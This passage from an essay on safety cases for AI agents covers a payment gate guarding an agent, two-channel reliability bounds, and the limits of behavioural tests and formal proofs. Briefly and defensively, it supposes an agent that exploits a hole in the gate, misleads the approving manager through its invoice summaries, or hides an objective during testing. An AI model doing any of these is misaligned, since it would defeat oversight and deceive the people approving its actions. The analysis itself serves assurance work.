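The bound covers only assumptions somebody has written down. If the agent can also buy things with a company card and nobody has thought of this, the sum has no term for it. Bloomfield and Rushby's method for safety cases, described in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), therefore records doubts and missing assumptions and includes them when calculating confidence in a claim. The probabilities are often little more than informed guesses. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute values their method produces for higher-level claims, and recommend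 using them only for comparisons. The sum is likewise useful for showing which doubt matters most.

Aviation has a much stricter target of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows where this number can come from. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years flies about 10 million hours in total. If ten systems can each cause a catastrophe in ten ways, there are 100 ways for one to happen. For the fleet to expect no more than one catastrophe in its lifetime, each of these can have a probability of at most about one in a billion per hour.

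The aviation target of one in a billion per hour is about 1 in 114,000 per year, so the doubt about the proof alone would exceed it. The payment example's 1.11 in 1,000 per year is about 127 times the target. A company can accept more risk with payments than an airline can with flights, because a wrong payment rarely causes a death.

Testing alone can't establish such low rates. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system has run for *n* hours without failure and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failure is only about 50%. Even those odds for a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. But if engineers are already 95% confident that the system has no faults, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* such hours likely. A test of 10,000 hours can then justify a first year in which a small fleet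 flies 100,000 hours, and experience from that year helps to justify the next.

A proof can supply part of that initial confidence. It may therefore strengthen a safety case more than its small term in the sum suggests, because it lets a practical amount of testing support a much stronger claim.

### Pairing an ordinary system with one that may be perfect

Many nuclear plants have two separate systems, called channels, that can each shut down the reactor. Multiplying the channels' failure rates can underestimate how often both fail, because some emergencies are harder than others. Suppose 1% of emergencies are hard, and each channel fails in 10% of the hard ones and in none of the rest. Each channel then fails in 1 in 1,000 emergencies overall, and multiplying gives 1 in a million for both. But even if the channels fail independently within the hard cases, both fail in 1 in 10,000 emergencies,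 which is a hundred times as often.

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying is valid. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, in the early 1990s. The main protection system had about 100,000 lines of software and was allowed to fail in at most 1 in 1,000 emergencies. The backup was hard-wired and simple enough that it might have had no design faults. Assessors can estimate the probability that such a backup has any fault, rather than how often it fails.

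Let p_A be the probability that the main channel A fails in a randomly chosen emergency, and p_B the probability that the backup B is imperfect. The reactor is in danger only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect backup, which is that it fails whenever A does. This gives

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

The multiplication is valid because B either has a fault or doesn't, and this stays the same from one emergency to the next. So if we already know p_A, learning that B has a fault doesn't change the probability that A will fail this time.

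Littlewood and Rushby call a channel "perfect" if it never fails in a way that matters for safety, however long it runs. Because the specification may be wrong, even a correct proof is only evidence that p_B, the probability that the channel is imperfect, is small. For a thoroughly verified channel, they consider values of p_B between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but they acknowledge that nobody had experience with such estimates.

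In practice assessors don't know p_A and p_B, and their doubts about the two may be connected. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood the requirements, B's developers may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby assign these shared causes a probability C and assume that a shared cause makes the whole system fail:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates for the case without a shared cause. With C at 1 in 100,000, P_A at 1 in 1,000 and P_B at 1 in 100, the bound is about 2 in 100,000. If better engineering reduces both P_A and P_B to 1 in 10,000, their product becomes a thousand times smaller, but the bound only falls to about 1 in 100,000, because C now accounts for almost all of the bound. British guidance for nuclear plants recommends not claiming a value below 1 in 100,000 for shared causes.

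### When does a gate around an AI earn this credit?

A simple channel can also watch a complicated one that does the work, as the payment gate does with the agent. For this arrangement, Littlewood and Rushby derive the bound

rate of accidents ≤ M + F_A × P_B

where F_A is how often the working channel does something unsafe, P_B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures caused by parts they share. Suppose the agent attempts 20 unapproved payments a year and P_B is 1 in 1,000. The product is 0.02 a year, or one unapproved payment in 50 years, although nobody has proved anything about the agent.

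But the product assumes that the agent behaves the same way whether or not the gate has a hole. An agent that finds a hole may use it repeatedly, so its rate of unsafe payments may depend on whether there is one. A weaker claim still holds. If the gate has no hole, no unapproved payment gets through it, however hard the agent tries, so the chance that one ever does is at most P_B, here 1 in 1,000, as long as the gate stays the same. The company should claim this figure, add the risks outside the gate, and take no credit for the agent's good behaviour.

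This credit requires every payment to pass through the gate, and the gate must not rely on AI to determine what is happening. For instance, an ordinary navigation system can check whether an AI-flown drone is inside its permitted airspace and take over if it leaves. A self-driving car is harder to guard, because a guard usually needs AI to recognise other road users. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software classified the victim as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and unknown, so it never correctly predicted the victim's path. A guard that used the same classifications would have made the same mistake.

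The payment gate can read the amount and payee directly from the order. But if the manager sees only the agent's summary of each invoice, the agent can cause a wrong approval without tampering with the gate. The approval screen should therefore show the amount and payee from the order.

The gate must also check a property that corresponds closely to the danger. In 1997, an American Airlines Airbus was in a series of stalls when a monitor flagged one of its data connections as failed. The automatic reset that followed blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but its designers had decided that any roll faster than 40 degrees per second must be a false reading, and the aircraft really was rolling that fast.

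False alarms can thus be dangerous too, and so can attempts to avoid them. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 ran out of fuel on a flight from Hong Kong to London, although other tanks held plenty. A separate unit measured the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored that unit's alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect the designers did this to prevent false alarms. They recommend that monitors check properties taken from the safety case instead of from the requirements for individual components. In this aircraft, a monitor that checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks would have revealed the problem much earlier.

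A payment gate is an easy case by comparison. If it wrongly blocks a payment, the supplier usually gets the money a day late.

### Should a safety case rely on the AI?

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that strong assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how a component works, which nobody has for a trained neural network. A safety case for a dangerous system should therefore put as little trust as possible in the AI and rely on simpler guards that engineers understand. They consider the proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative, and they argue that proofs about neural networks are often closer to checks that rule out certain kinds of fault than to proofs that a program is correct. On this view, a proof about the payment gate deserves much more weight than a proof about the language model behind it.

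One objection is that many guards need AI, as in the self-driving car. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and propose several layers. A second AI system, built differently from the first, handles most dangerous situations, and an ordinary emergency brake handles the rest. The safety case then relies on the brake, while the second AI system makes sudden stops rare enough for passengers to tolerate. But Bloomfield and Rushby admit that emergency braking doesn't prevent every kind of accident.

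The safety engineer Philip Koopman raises a different objection. Bloomfield and Rushby want an argument in which the main claim follows logically from the smaller ones. Koopman says this is impossible for self-driving cars, because nobody can fully predict what happens on a road. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the argument can still be logically complete if it lists what engineers don't know as a remaining doubt, which somebody then has to monitor or show to be negligible.

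That reply seems right about the form of the argument, but it doesn't reduce the doubts. A reviewer can probably judge each one for the payments agent. But the hazards of a general-purpose AI depend on what people use it for, and Bloomfield and Rushby themselves expect only weak assurance from guards built on general rules.

### What can tests of behaviour establish?

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, May 2026) criticises the evidence that developers now offer most often, the results of behavioural tests. These tests can show that an AI model has a certain ability or that its error rate stays within a limit, but not that it has no hidden objective, because a model that hides its objective during the test gives the same answers as a model without one. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if nobody independent can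 reproduce the check, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim.

They propose adding evidence from inside the network. In one study they cite, simple classifiers that read a model's internal values caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Such a classifier might respond to something that merely accompanies deception, so they want three kinds of internal evidence to agree. Even if all three agreed, the evidence would be statistical and not a formal proof.

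Some defenders of testing reply that behavioural tests can give useful bounds on risk as part of a safety case, as they do in aviation. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how aircraft fail much better than how AI models fail, and that physics limits what an aircraft can do. Another reply is that protections around an AI model can limit the damage it does, whatever its objectives. Seth and Sankarapu answer that laws often require information about the model itself, not only about those protections.

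The second reply is strong where a gate can recognise the dangerous action. The proof about the payment gate holds whatever the language model outputs, so the company can rule out unapproved payments through the gate without knowing whether the model has a hidden objective. But the proof doesn't show whether the agent tries to mislead the manager. And if no gate can recognise the harm, as with subtly bad medical advice, hidden objectives still matter, and nobody has a formula for "has no hidden objective" that a checker could prove.

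Their claim about what laws require is less well supported than their argument about tests. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents, but checked only four against the original legal text. They also accept that a developer may be able to comply by documenting its own procedures, so a regulator who wants to know about hidden objectives may receive only a description of how the developer looked for them.

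### Does a proof earn too much trust?

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities that formal verification had not caught in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in code that nobody had verified. One of these made the messaging app Signal fail to decrypt some messages. The other four were in the verified specifications and proofs, and included a wrong constant and a false proof. Kobeissi calls the gap between what people claim about verification and what it has established "verification theatre".

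Karthikeyan Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, develops libcrux. A week after Kobeissi submitted the first version of the paper, Bhargavan's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) explained what the company's proofs cover. The proofs can rule out whole classes of bugs in the verified modules and let reviewers concentrate on the rest. An older library, HACL*, has 245,000 lines of verified source code, parts of which run in Firefox and Linux. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications, while users more often found bugs in the small unverified parts.

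Bhargavan also wrote in February that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. The June version of Kobeissi's paper reports four faults in specifications and proofs, so that statement is out of date. Still, most of the faults found were outside the verified part, as Bhargavan would expect. These cases are a reason to state exactly what a proof covers, not to abandon proofs.

Misplaced trust in a proof can add more risk than the proof removes. Suppose a reviewer is so impressed by a proof that they skip the check on the bank credentials, and the risk to the credentials doubles to 2 in 1,000. The sum bound then rises from 1.11 to 2.11 in 1,000. This increase is a hundred times the reduction that a perfect proof could bring.

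### What a certificate should record

Kobeissi also compared libcrux with a verified library from Amazon. Both had the same kinds of fault, but the projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs, reran the proofs after changes and told users what the proofs covered. A certificate can give this information to people who will never read the proof.

The certificate should identify the exact version of the system and state the property both in plain words and as a formula, so that an accountant and an engineer can check whether the two versions agree. Each assumption needs evidence and a person responsible for checking whether it is still true. The certificate should also list the tool and any bound or fairness assumption used with it, the monitored conditions, and the events that void the certificate.

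This is different from a certificate for a single action. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that an agent attach a cryptographic proof to an action, such as approving an invoice. The recipient can then check that the action obeys an agreed formula without trusting the agent. Gabbay notes that the certificate doesn't show that the formula is the right one. A company could use both kinds, but any mistake in the formula would affect both.

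For the payments agent, the certificate might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| System | Payment gate 3.2, identified by a digital fingerprint of the compiled program |
| Use | Paying suppliers' invoices from one account, with one approver |
| Property in plain words | The gate orders a payment only after the finance manager has approved the same invoice number, amount and payee. Each approval covers one payment. |
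| Property as a formula | For every invoice i, amount a and payee b: (¬pay(i,a,b) W approve(i,a,b)) ∧ □(pay(i,a,b) → ○(¬pay(i,a,b) W approve(i,a,b))) |
| Not covered | Whether invoices are genuine, and whether approved payments eventually go out |
| Tool and result | NuSMV 2.6, proved for all runs of a model with three invoices, without a bound on length or a fairness assumption. The checker also found a run that includes a payment, so the result isn't vacuous. |
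| Monitored conditions | Every transfer on the bank statement matches a *pay* in the gate's log (daily). The manager rejects faulty test requests (monthly). |
| Events that void it | A new version of the gate, its compiler or the bank's interface; a new tool for the agent; a new language model; a second approver; a transfer without a matching *pay* |

The assumptions have their own table, with the one most likely to fail at the top:

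| Assumption | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| The manager reads each request before approving it | Rejected 19 of 20 faulty test requests | Internal auditor |
| Only the gate can use the bank credentials | Security testers spent two weeks in the agent's sandbox without reaching them | Head of IT security |
| The bank moves money only on orders with these credentials | Contract with the bank, list of cards and standing orders | Treasurer |
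| The gate behaves like the model | Refinement proof, rerun after every change | Lead developer |
| The gate treats all invoices alike, so three in the model are enough | Code review by a second engineer | Lead developer |

The first assumption is the weakest. The manager missed one of 20 faulty requests, which is compatible with missing as many as a quarter in the long run. The company would gain more from a clearer approval screen than from a second proof about the gate.

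Suppose the supplier now replaces the language model overnight. Lee and colleagues point out that the company using the model may not control such updates, so it can't count on keeping the system as it was certified. The proof about the gate still holds, but the evidence about the manager and the credentials may not. The certificate is therefore void until the security testers have retested the sandbox and the auditor has sent new faulty requests. In the meantime, the agent could still prepare payments for a clerk to enter by hand.
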